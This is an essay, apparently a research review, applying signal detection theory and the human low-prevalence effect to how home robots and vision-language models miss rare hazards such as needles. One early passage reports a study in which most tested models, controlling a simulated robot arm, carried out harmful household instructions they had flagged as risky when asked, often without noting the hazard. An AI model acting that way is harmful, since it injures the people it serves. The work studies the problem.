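# Rare-target miss rates as a model for hazard detection by embodied AI

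## Rare hazards and the arithmetic of detection errors

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a household robot or a driverless car. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) also lists warehouse robots, inspection drones and assistive robots in healthcare as common forms. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field at the intersection of physical embodiment and autonomy. This distinguishes it from factory arms, which have little autonomy, and chatbots, which have some autonomy but no body. Many embodied AI systems interpret their surroundings with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text.

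Perlo and colleagues list elder care among the existing uses of embodied AI, and physical harm and loss of privacy among the risks. Each risk gives a home robot a kind of target, an object it has to detect. An uncapped needle on a table is an example of a dangerous target. Home care now brings syringes and lancets into ordinary rooms. *Healthy Aging Requires a Healthy Home Care Workforce* reports that a home care aide has about a 2% risk each year of at least one sharps injury, and that used sharps lying around the home are among the risk factors. *Understanding sharps injuries in home healthcare* found that about 35% of nurses and 6% of aides had been injured by a used sharp at some point in their home care careers.

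A sensitive target, such as a medical record on a desk, injures nobody, but a robot that fails to recognise it may photograph it or carry it into a room full of visitors. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) hid medical records, social security cards and similar items among other objects in simulated rooms and had VLMs list everything sensitive in view. The models did worse than human raters, who were almost perfect, and their performance fell as the rooms held more objects.

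VLMs also do poorly at finding dangerous objects. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), where they explored simulated homes and reported hazards, the best model reached an F1 score of about 34.7%, against 98.0% for a human inspector. (F1 combines the share of hazards found with the share of reports that are correct.) Newer models can do well when asked directly about risk. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve VLMs, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on household instructions that would cause harm if a robot carried them out. Asked whether the instruction was risky, ten of the twelve said yes in more than 87% of cases. When the same models controlled a simulated robot arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the model's written notes never mentioned the hazard or the victim. The model may still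 have noticed the danger, since the notes come after the action. But asking a model about risk hints that something may be wrong, and a robot doesn't get that hint while it works.

Hazards were also common in that test, where 91 of the 103 scenes contained one. They are rare in most homes, and people are bad at finding rare things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. In laboratory tasks, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30 or 40% when experimenters made targets rarer and changed nothing else. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

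The proposal is to use this research on human screening as a model for machines. If it is right, findings about people will predict when a robot will miss rare objects, and remedies that help people will also reduce the robot's misses. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) already compares VLMs with people on classic visual-search tasks, using human data from the laboratory of Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist whose work on rare targets founded much of the field. Any such comparison needs a way of counting errors that works for both people and machines.

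### Four outcomes

An inspection is one or more looks that end in a decision about whether a target is present. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes the four possible outcomes for airport screening. If a bag contains a knife, sending it for a second search is a hit and letting it through is a miss. If the bag is harmless, sending it for a second search is a false alarm and letting it through is a correct rejection. A home robot would inspect a table instead of a bag, and alert a carer instead of requesting a second search.

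Five quantities follow from counting these outcomes:

- The hit rate (H) is the share of target-present inspections that end in an alarm. Engineers call it recall.
- The miss rate is the share of target-present inspections that end without one, or 1 − H.
- The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of target-absent inspections that end in an alarm.
- Prevalence (p) is the share of all inspections in which a target is present.
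- Positive predictive value (PPV), which engineers call precision, is the share of alarms that are real.

H and F describe how the detector responds to each kind of scene. PPV describes what an alarm is worth to the person who receives it, and it depends on prevalence as well:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator counts correct alarms and the denominator counts all alarms. When p is tiny, the false-alarm term, (1 − p)F, makes up most of the denominator unless F is tiny too.

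### Two curves and a cut

Signal detection theory explains how the same detector can produce many different pairs of H and F. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it. On this view, a person can make an error without guessing, by accurately reporting evidence that noise has made too high or too low.

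Suppose that each inspection of a table yields one number, the strength of the evidence for a needle. The glint of a teaspoon raises the number when no needle is there, and bad light lowers it when one is. Over many inspections, the numbers from tables without needles form a bell curve, and the numbers from tables with needles form another bell curve that sits further to the right but overlaps the first. Evidence above a certain cut produces an alarm. H is the share of the curve for tables with needles that lies above the cut, and F is the share of the curve for tables without them that lies above it. Moving the cut raises or lowers H and F together, so raising H while lowering F requires moving the curves further apart.

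Two numbers describe this picture. Discriminability (d′, read "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the distance of the cut from the midpoint between them. Nobody has to observe the curves to calculate either. Write z(x) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of its area to the left, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1; Excel supplies it as NORMSINV. Put the peak of the target-absent curve at 0, the peak of the target-present curve at d′ and the cut at k, and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtraction removes the cut, and averaging locates it:

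d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The expression for c equals k − d′/2. It is zero at the midpoint, positive when the cut favours "absent" and negative when it favours "present". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the standard guide to these formulas, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c. In their example, the curves are 2 standard deviations apart and the cut is at 0.5. The hit rate is then 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%, so d′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and c = −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. Researchers often call d′ "sensitivity", which in medicine means the hit rate.

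Separating sensitivity from criterion matters because raw scores mix the two. Wixted imagines two people taking a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, while the other recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. Their overall scores are 84% and 74% correct, which looks like a difference in memory. Yet both have a d′ of about 2, and they differ only in how readily they answer "old". Mistaking a change in criterion for a change in sensitivity leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has moved and not because they see less well.

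Researchers now apply the same formulas to machines. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested a VLM system on photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of them unsafe. The system flagged 10 of the unsafe buildings, a hit rate of 27.0%, and none of the other 28. A false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z, so Zhou used a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of buildings in each group. This makes H = 10.5/38 and F = 0.5/29, which give d′ = 1.521 and c = +1.354. These values suggest that, despite its low hit rate, the system had useful evidence of damage but a cut far towards "safe". With the same d′ and a neutral cut, the hit rate would be about 78% and the false-alarm rate about 22%. The estimate is loose because, with no false alarms, the value of F comes entirely from the correction.

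This analysis can be applied to a model that contains no bell curves. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping "functional, not literal", a way to break performance into parts. The analysis does assume a shape for the curves, and the usual assumption, that both have the same width, often fails. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional baggage screeners to call more bags suspicious, d′ fell, although that instruction should move only the cut. Their results fit a target-absent curve 0.5 to 0.6 times as wide as the target-present curve. This is likely because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, just as a needle must be harder to spot on a patterned rug than on a white tabletop. Cacioli found a similar inequality in all 42 conditions of a study of three language models, though the models were answering factual questions, not looking at scenes.

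### A home-care robot in numbers

An invented example shows what the formulas imply when targets are rare. A home-care robot makes 200 inspections a day, and 1 in 1,000 contains a hazard, so p = 0.001. Its detector has a d′ of 3, with curves of equal width and the cut midway between them, so c = 0. This is a good detector. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses d′ to score VLMs on judging whether two photographs show the same animal, labels a d′ of 3 "near ceiling".

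The cut lies 1.5 standard deviations from each peak. A bell curve has 6.7% of its area beyond that distance on one side, so the detector misses 6.7% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 6.7% of inspections with no hazard. The average counts over 100,000 inspections, which take the robot 500 days, are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 93 hits | 7 misses | 100 |
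| Hazard absent | 6,670 false alarms | 93,230 correct rejections | 99,900 |

Both error rates are 6.7%, but the detector misses 7 hazards and raises 6,670 false alarms, because 100 inspections contain a hazard and 99,900 do not. Of the 6,763 alarms, 93 are real, so the PPV is about 1.4%. The carer receives about 13 false alarms a day and a real one about every five days. If half of all inspections contained a hazard, the same detector at the same threshold would have a PPV of 93%.

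An inspection without an alarm is harder to interpret. The chance that a hazard is present anyway is only about 1 in 14,000, but that is mainly because hazards are rare. The robot still misses one hazard in 15, or about one every 75 days.

These figures are optimistic. With Zhou's d′ of 1.52 instead of 3, a neutral cut would miss about 22% of hazards and produce some 45 false alarms a day. The miss rate also rises, from 6.7% to about 23%, if the peaks stay 3 apart and the cut stays in place but the target-present curve has twice the spread of the target-absent curve, as in the baggage data. The false-alarm rate stays the same in that case.

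Overall accuracy, the share of all inspections that end in a correct decision, hides nearly all of this. The example detector is 93.3% accurate. At the robot's prevalence, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, because it is wrong only in the 100 inspections that contain a hazard, but it finds none of those hazards. Teachers of machine learning warn students about this early. The slides for *Introduction to Data Mining* (2021) describe a model that answers "no" to all of 1,000 cases, 10 of them positive, and scores 99%. Google's machine-learning course describes a similar model that scores 99% "despite being useless". Averaging the hit rate with the correct-rejection rate ranks the two detectors correctly, giving 93.3% for the example detector and 50% for the one that never raises an alarm. But that average still changes with the cut, as it did for Wixted's two people, who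 scored differently despite having equal memories.

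## Why people miss rare targets

Caruso and colleagues trace modern research on the low-prevalence effect to an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005 as *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. People searched computer displays that loosely imitated X-rays of luggage and reported whether each one held a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays held one, and 30% when 1 display in 100 did.

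People get less practice at recognising rare targets, but that can't account for how much more often they miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this by comparing performance over similar numbers of targets. People missed 41% of the about 40 targets in a run of 4,000 displays at 1% prevalence, but only 11% of the about 34 targets in the first 100 displays at 34% prevalence.

### A stricter criterion

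The leading explanation is that people who expect few targets shift their criterion, requiring more evidence before they answer "present". If so, false alarms should fall as misses rise.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports both misses and false alarms. Observers looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, in displays of 3 to 18 objects, where the other objects were toys, fruit and vegetables, clothing and birds. When the share of displays with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. Calculated from these averages, d′ (sensitivity) is 3.7 at both levels, while c (bias toward answering "absent") rises from 0.59 to 1.37. The observers could still distinguish tools from other objects equally well, but they were much less willing to answer "present" when tools were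 rare.

That reluctance is often sensible. If almost no bag contains a knife, a doubtful shape in an X-ray is probably something else, and a screener who stops every doubtful bag will hold up the queue needlessly. In decision theory, the best criterion depends on how often targets appear and how bad each kind of error is. A strict criterion becomes dangerous when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is with a needle in a home.

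### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff explained their own results differently. They argued that after hundreds of displays without a tool, people press "absent" so quickly that they notice the tool a moment too late. They gave half of their 20 observers an extra key that reversed the previous answer. With that key, the miss rate was 4% at 50% prevalence and 10% at 2%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in a group of ten. About 94% of the corrections turned a miss into a hit. Observers without the key also seem to have noticed some of their mistakes, because they slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool, even without being told they had missed it.

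But the correction key didn't remove the change in criterion. With corrections counted, the false-alarm rate was 0.80% at 50% prevalence and 0.03% at 2%. Calculated from the averages, c was 0.33 and 1.07, a change about as large as the one without the key. These values are rough, since each false-alarm rate is based on fewer than ten errors. Still, slips of the finger would reduce hits and false alarms by the same proportion. Someone who pressed "absent" out of habit on a quarter of the displays would lose a quarter of each, but in this experiment nearly all the false alarms disappeared.

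People often miss some types of rare targets even when they can correct their answers, as Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in a 2009 reply, *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) ran a similar test with road scenes in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*. Licensed drivers could change each answer before moving on, but their miss rate was still almost twice as high when hazards were rare. Making people slow down doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment that Fleck and Mitroff discuss, observers who received "speeding tickets" for fast answers still missed many rare targets.

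Hasty key presses probably cause some misses in fast, repetitive tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's observers took less than three seconds per display on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so this explanation fits their work less well.

### Giving up early

People can also miss a target because they never look at it. In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a model with two thresholds. One sets how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target. The other, the quitting threshold, sets how long the person searches before answering "absent". When targets become rare, people demand more evidence for each item and stop sooner. Someone checking a kitchen table for needles would be quicker to dismiss an ambiguous glint, and might also stop with half of the objects unexamined.

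Eye tracking supports the idea of early quitting. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which 10% of displays held a target. In 76% of the misses, the person's eyes never landed on the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that searchers look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Incomplete search seems to account for a smaller share of misses in radiology, a little over a third according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

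People also quit sooner when they have recently been finding targets quickly. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters secretly inserted a target into the display partway through a search to control how long people took to find one. When targets appeared after about two seconds, people spent 25% less time searching displays that had no target than they did without the manipulation, a difference of more than three seconds. They also looked at fewer items before quitting than people whose targets appeared after four seconds.

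In the other 24% of misses in the eye-tracking experiment, people looked straight at the target and failed to report it. When targets were rare, people's eyes rested more briefly on harmless items and longer on targets. Becker and colleagues explain this with a model in which evidence about an item builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor". When targets are rare, the starting point moves towards "distractor". A person then dismisses harmless items quickly, but needs more evidence to recognise a target and sometimes never gets enough.

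People miss more targets when they stop searching too early or fail to recognize a target they have looked at. Signal detection theory can't separate these two causes using hits and false alarms counted over whole displays, so a higher criterion (c) could mean either that people rejected the target or that they never looked at it.

### Scenes without an "absent" key

Quitting a search is easy to define when people look at one still image after another, but a lifeguard watching a pool has no image to finish and no "absent" key to press. If people missed rare targets more often only because they quit early or pressed a key too hastily, rarity shouldn't matter in work like the lifeguard's.

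In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) had students watch 35 coloured discs that kept changing colour. During a 15-minute session, a disc turned green for two seconds either 60 or 10 times, and students pressed a key whenever they saw one. They missed a larger share of the green discs when these were rare, and reacted more slowly to the ones they caught. A later experiment also measured students' alertness by having them detect flashes, and found no difference between the common and rare conditions.

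Becker and colleagues compared moving and still displays. People looked for a letter among 24 similar shapes. In the moving version, the shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, and a target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. In the still version, each display lasted six seconds. Across both versions, people found 43.5% of rare targets and 48.4% of more common ones, and the gap was about the same size in each version. People did worst on rare targets in moving displays, finding 37.3% of them.

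The comparison has weaknesses. The still displays stayed on the screen for six seconds whichever key people pressed, so quitting early saved them no time there either. The researchers didn't track eye movements, and some people watching the moving shapes may have stopped searching for a while. The effect was also small, about five percentage points.

Even so, both studies found more misses for rare targets in a task with no "absent" key. The low-prevalence effect therefore doesn't depend on early quitting or hasty key presses, though they may add to it. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity affects how people select what to examine. In their account, people form a quick first impression of the scene that gives every item a score, based on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. They look closely only at items that score above a cutoff, and the cutoff is higher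 when the target is rare.

Chan and Chan's results fit this account less well. Adding more discs did not make rare targets especially slow to find, as it should have if people were selecting fewer discs to examine. This suggests that rarity changed what people decided about a disc after noticing it. The question remains open, because when the students looked for two colours at once, they searched more efficiently for the more common colour.

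When people search for two kinds of target, one kind can be rare even if targets as a whole are common. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, half of all periods contained a target letter, but one letter appeared in 40% of periods and the other in 10%. People found the more common letter 41.4% of the time and the rarer one 36.8% of the time. A general tendency to give up early would have affected both letters equally.

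### Ultra-rare items and professional searchers

Few laboratories can test targets as rare as real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite one gun for every 116,394 airport screenings. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of hand luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these on only 27% of occasions, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

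Mitroff and Biggs found that a logarithmic curve fit the relation between frequency and detection very well (adjusted R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. But the players were not professional screeners, as Smithsonian Magazine points out. The items also differed in shape and size, so some rare ones may have been harder to see for reasons other than rarity.

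In professional searches, a specific type of target is often rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The same would be true of hazards in a home. If 1 inspection in 1,000 contains a hazard and a tenth of hazards are needles, a needle turns up once in 10,000 inspections.

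*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from undercover tests at US airports, where the way testers hid the weapons may have mattered as much as how rare the weapons were. The 30% figure comes from a better-controlled study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), who slipped known cases into the normal work of a breast-screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the cases were positive.

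Other evidence from radiology is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study from 2003 in which prevalence had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. That result doesn't rule out a change in criterion, because some measures of accuracy stay the same when the criterion changes.

Kosovicheva and colleagues tested drivers on road hazards, using scenes closer to those a robot or driverless car would meet. They showed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether the clip contained a hazard such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Their experiments varied how often hazards appeared and what feedback drivers received on their answers.

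| Condition | Miss rate, commoner hazards | Miss rate, rarer hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18.2% (at 50% prevalence) | 39.7% (at 4%) |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct each answer | 18.0% (at 50%) | 34.1% (at 4%) |
| Feedback on misses only | 16.1% (at 50%) | 25.6% (at 4%) |
| No feedback after clips | 23.6% (at 50%) | 26.6% (at 4%) |
| Feedback after every clip, lower prevalence | 36.6% (at 10%) | 56.9% (at 1%) |

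In the first condition, c rose from 0.24 to 0.99 while d′ showed no reliable change. Practice can't explain the result, because the miss rate was still only 18.9% in the first 40 clips at 50% prevalence, which held about as many hazards as the whole session at 4%. The figure for 1% prevalence is less certain, because each driver saw just five hazards, so a single miss changed that driver's rate by 20 percentage points. Warning some of those drivers about the effect beforehand made no reliable difference.

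Suppose a person with the same d′ of 3 inspects the home in the robot example, starts from a neutral criterion and then shifts it by 0.75, as these drivers did. The miss rate rises from 6.7% to about 23%, so the person misses a hazard about every 22 days instead of every 75. False alarms fall from about 13 a day to between two and three, so the family would probably think the person had improved.

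### Sixty-two comparisons

In July 2026 Caruso and colleagues combined the results of experiments that compared a low target prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with a medium one, between 40% and 60%. They found 62 usable comparisons in 29 publications. For each they calculated Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged. A negative g for the criterion means that people were more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare.

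The average criterion shift was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect for psychology. The average effect on d′ was 0.13, with an interval that includes zero (−0.11 to 0.37). Across many tasks, rarity made people more reluctant to answer "present" without reliably changing how well they could tell targets from other things.

The size of the shift varied widely. Caruso and colleagues calculate that a new study could find a value anywhere from about −3.50, a very large effect, to −0.10, a barely detectable one. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or with the type of image or the time allowed.

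The true average may be smaller than 1.80. Shifts tended to be largest in small studies, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely cause, and that missing studies would be unlikely to overturn the finding. They identified about 140 effects that met their criteria but could analyse fewer than half, because the publications lacked the necessary data.

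Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, and few studies have gone below 1%. The robot in the example works at 0.1%. Extending the existing trends to that level gives conflicting predictions. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Going from 1% to 0.1% is a difference of only 0.9 percentage points, so the criterion should hardly move. On the logarithmic curve from Airport Scanner, the same step should reduce detections as much as the step from 10% to 1%.

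The road experiments fit the logarithmic curve better. The drivers' criterion moved by 0.75 between 50% and 4% prevalence, a difference of 46 points. It still moved by 0.26 or 0.63, depending on which session came first, between 10% and 1%, a difference of nine points. If that pattern continues below 1%, people will miss more hazards at the robot's prevalence than most laboratory results suggest.

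### When rarity makes people less strict

Caruso and colleagues also found that when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had answered correctly, the criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger than with no feedback. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback at the end of each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from a single publication.

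Without feedback, rarity can instead shift people's criterion toward reporting a target. In a 2018 study, Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The researchers found similar changes when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. They called this prevalence-induced concept change, because people's idea of what counts as a target expands as targets become rare.

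Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback changed how people responded when blue dots became rare. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of dots from the blue half of the color range dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then became stricter about what they called blue if they got feedback, and less strict if they didn't. d′ hardly changed in either condition.

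Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady, but that the information they use depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can notice only their own answers. Someone who keeps answering "not blue" may start to suspect a mistake and answer "blue" more often. With feedback, people learn that blue dots are rare and that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "blue" less often.

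A strict criterion can also outlast the feedback that produced it. In a second experiment, people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback became less strict as rounded shapes grew rare, but those who had just finished the feedback condition stayed strict without it.

The opposite shift seems weaker when people have to search a scene. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, they missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner when no target was there. Without feedback, neither misses nor search times changed reliably, but false alarms increased. In the road experiments, removing the feedback after each clip eliminated the low-prevalence effect but did not make drivers less strict.

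However, the low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their observers still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. But the observers saw the prevalence on screen before each set of displays, so they didn't need feedback to know that tools would be scarce. Becker and colleagues found their smaller effect without giving feedback or, as far as they describe, telling observers the prevalence.

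Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how much rarity increases misses in jobs where feedback is scarce. The kind of mistake that feedback reveals also matters. Drivers usually find out at once when they brake for no reason, but they may never learn that they overlooked a hazard unless there is a crash. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that regularly noticing false alarms makes drivers less likely to respond to real hazards. A carer who searches rooms for needles would be in a similar position, since every false alarm visibly wastes effort and most missed needles go unnoticed.

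### Experience against instructions

If expectations drive the criterion, telling people the true prevalence should correct it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) tested this with 48 students who played firefighters in a smoke-filled virtual building. Each mission contained 25 gas cylinders. The students had to remove the explosive ones, which they could recognise by their width, and then rescue a trapped person.

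During training, half of the students faced an average of two explosive cylinders per mission and half faced six. For the test, the researchers split each group again, so that some students faced the same number as before and others faced more or fewer. Before the test, they correctly told every student whether to expect far fewer, a lot more or a similar number.

The instruction didn't fully replace what the students had learned. Among those tested with two explosive cylinders, students who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two. Alarms, slower movement and the threat of an explosion made the students feel more pressure but didn't change this result. Among students tested with six, the training made no difference to how many harmless cylinders they removed.

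Miss rates were low in every group, and training had no reliable effect on them. The experiment therefore shows that learned expectations can still affect false alarms despite correct instructions, but it does not reproduce the low-prevalence effect. Every mission contained at least one explosive cylinder, so the students never searched a building without one. Removing a harmless cylinder took only a little time, whereas leaving an explosive one meant failing the mission. Each group also had only 12 students, and they received no feedback during the test that might have helped them adjust.

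In the reverse case, which is more worrying for home safety, someone has checked safe rooms for months and then hears that needles are now likely. The students who trained with two cylinders and then faced six were closest to this case. They missed no more than the others, but the task was so easy that a modest rise in misses might not have shown up.

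## Find out whether the machine misses rare targets for the same reasons

A robot could miss rare hazards as often as a person does, but for a different reason. The reason matters because a remedy that works by changing a searcher's expectations won't help a detector that doesn't form any.

Hazards can be rare in the model's training images, in the homes where the robot works, or in what the model reads before it answers, such as its instructions, notes and log of recent inspections. Only this last kind of rarity closely resembles the situation of a person who has checked a hundred tables and found nothing.

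### Rare in the training images

A detector learns to recognise lancets from labelled pictures of them. If it trains on only a few, it may confuse lancets with pen caps, which lowers d′. It may also learn that "lancet" is usually the wrong answer, which raises c.

A calculation shows how strong that leaning can be. Suppose engineers train a model to estimate the probability of a hazard, using images with the same prevalence as the home in the example, 1 in 1,000. A well-trained model's estimate combines the evidence in the image with the prevalence in training:

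ln(odds of a hazard) = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln[p/(1 − p)]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common evidence of that strength is in rooms with a hazard than in rooms without one. With p = 0.001, the last term is −6.9, so the estimate passes 50% only when the likelihood ratio is above 999. If both bell curves have the same width, raising an alarm at 50% puts the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

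With a d′ of 3, c is 2.3 and the detector misses 79% of hazards. If it had trained on equal numbers of hazardous and safe rooms, c would be 0 and it would miss 6.7%. Engineers can correct this bias toward answering "safe" by adjusting the detector's scores, but that can't raise a low d′.

Detecting types of object that have few training examples is called long-tailed object detection. Much of the research uses LVIS, a collection of 164,000 images with 1,203 types of object, many of which appear only a few times. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (Gaba, 2025) reports that this imbalance biases detectors towards common types. Gaba also suggests that, in the features a detector computes, rare types may form small clusters inside the regions occupied by common ones, so the features of a lancet might fall among those of pens.

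Extra training on rare types raises scores for those types more than for the rest. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) added synthetic examples to LVIS until every type had at least 10, 100 or 1,000 images. Average precision rose by 0.8 to 3.9 points over all types and by 0.9 to 7.6 points for rare ones. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) gave more weight to types that are hard to detect, which raised the score for rare types by about 5 points and the overall score by about 1 point.

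These gains suggest that scarcity lowers discriminability. Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds, so it depends on how well the scores rank real lancets above other things. Subtracting the same amount from every lancet score would not change average precision.

Bias can still cause errors when a detector must choose between types for the same object. *DIALER* (2026) describes a traffic-camera system in which a detector might locate a truck correctly but label it a car. Correcting the labels, without changing which objects the detector found, raised average precision for four rare types of vehicle from 42.4% to 49.2%. Part of the lost precision therefore came from wrong labels, which could result from difficulty telling types apart or from a bias towards common labels.

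Having few training examples doesn't always hurt detection much. *Automated sign detection across the Electronic Babylonian Library* (2026) reports that a cuneiform sign detector scored between 0.23 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, for most of the rarest signs, which had about 100 training examples each. It scored 0.265 for the sign AN, which had 4,376. But it did far worse on a few rare signs, and scored zero on one of them.

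Vision-language models (VLMs) train on much broader collections of images and text than traditional detectors do, which should help with unusual objects. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) finds that models of this kind generally beat traditional detectors on LVIS, and attributes this to their better performance on rare object types. But *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 VLMs on 560 concepts and found that later releases did not always recognise them better, so a newer model isn't necessarily a safer choice.

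The human tendency to miss rare targets can also affect the model through its training labels. People who label images of thousands of rooms, most of them safe, may overlook some needles, and the model then trains on images of needles labelled "no hazard". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies how prevalence affects people who label images of blood cells.

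### Rare in the home

Once engineers stop training a detector and fix its threshold, it gives the same image the same score whatever came before. A needle that scores above the threshold in a home full of hazards also does so in a home that has one hazard a year. As prevalence falls, the PPV therefore falls, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same as long as the rooms and hazards look the same.

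The example detector misses 6.7% of hazards at any prevalence, so it shows no low-prevalence effect. But the people around it can cause one. A family tired of 13 false alarms a day might ask for a higher threshold, which would raise the miss rate just as it rises when a person becomes stricter. Software that keeps learning from uneventful days could also start to miss more hazards.

An older experiment shows that a machine can lack a human weakness. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave 60 people one second to find a named object in a computer-drawn scene, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. When the object was three to four times too large for the scene, people missed it more often, and d′ fell from 2.09 to 1.68. They missed 24% of giant objects and 12% of normal-sized ones even when they looked straight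 at them.

Three neural networks gave giant objects probabilities as high as they gave normal-sized ones. But one of them also gave a probability of 0.5 that a keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone. People rarely made this kind of mistake, because the keyboard was far too large to be a phone. Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant objects as a side effect of a useful habit of ruling out anything of the wrong size.

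The experiment varied size, not prevalence, and detectors have changed a lot since 2017. Still, it suggests why a frozen detector might avoid misses that expectations cause in people, and why it might raise false alarms that people wouldn't. A VLM may fall between the two, because its training covers what scenes usually contain. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests for this in medicine by measuring how often VLMs give the typical answer when an image shows unusual anatomy.

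### Reluctance without rarity

VLMs often miss hazards while raising few false alarms. Rarity produces this pattern in people, but VLMs can show it even when hazards are common. In Zhou's earthquake test, the system flagged only 27% of unsafe buildings, even though more than half of the buildings were unsafe. In the full dataset, 740 of the 1,306 buildings were unsafe.

Zhou also replaced the model's own description of each building with a correct one. This raised d′ from 1.52 to 2.42 but lowered c only from 1.35 to 0.91, so the model was still biased towards answering "safe". Adding a pattern of internal activity that the model produces for frightening pictures reduced this bias more. It lowered c by 1.5 and raised the hit rate to 75.7%, but it also lowered d′ by 0.5.

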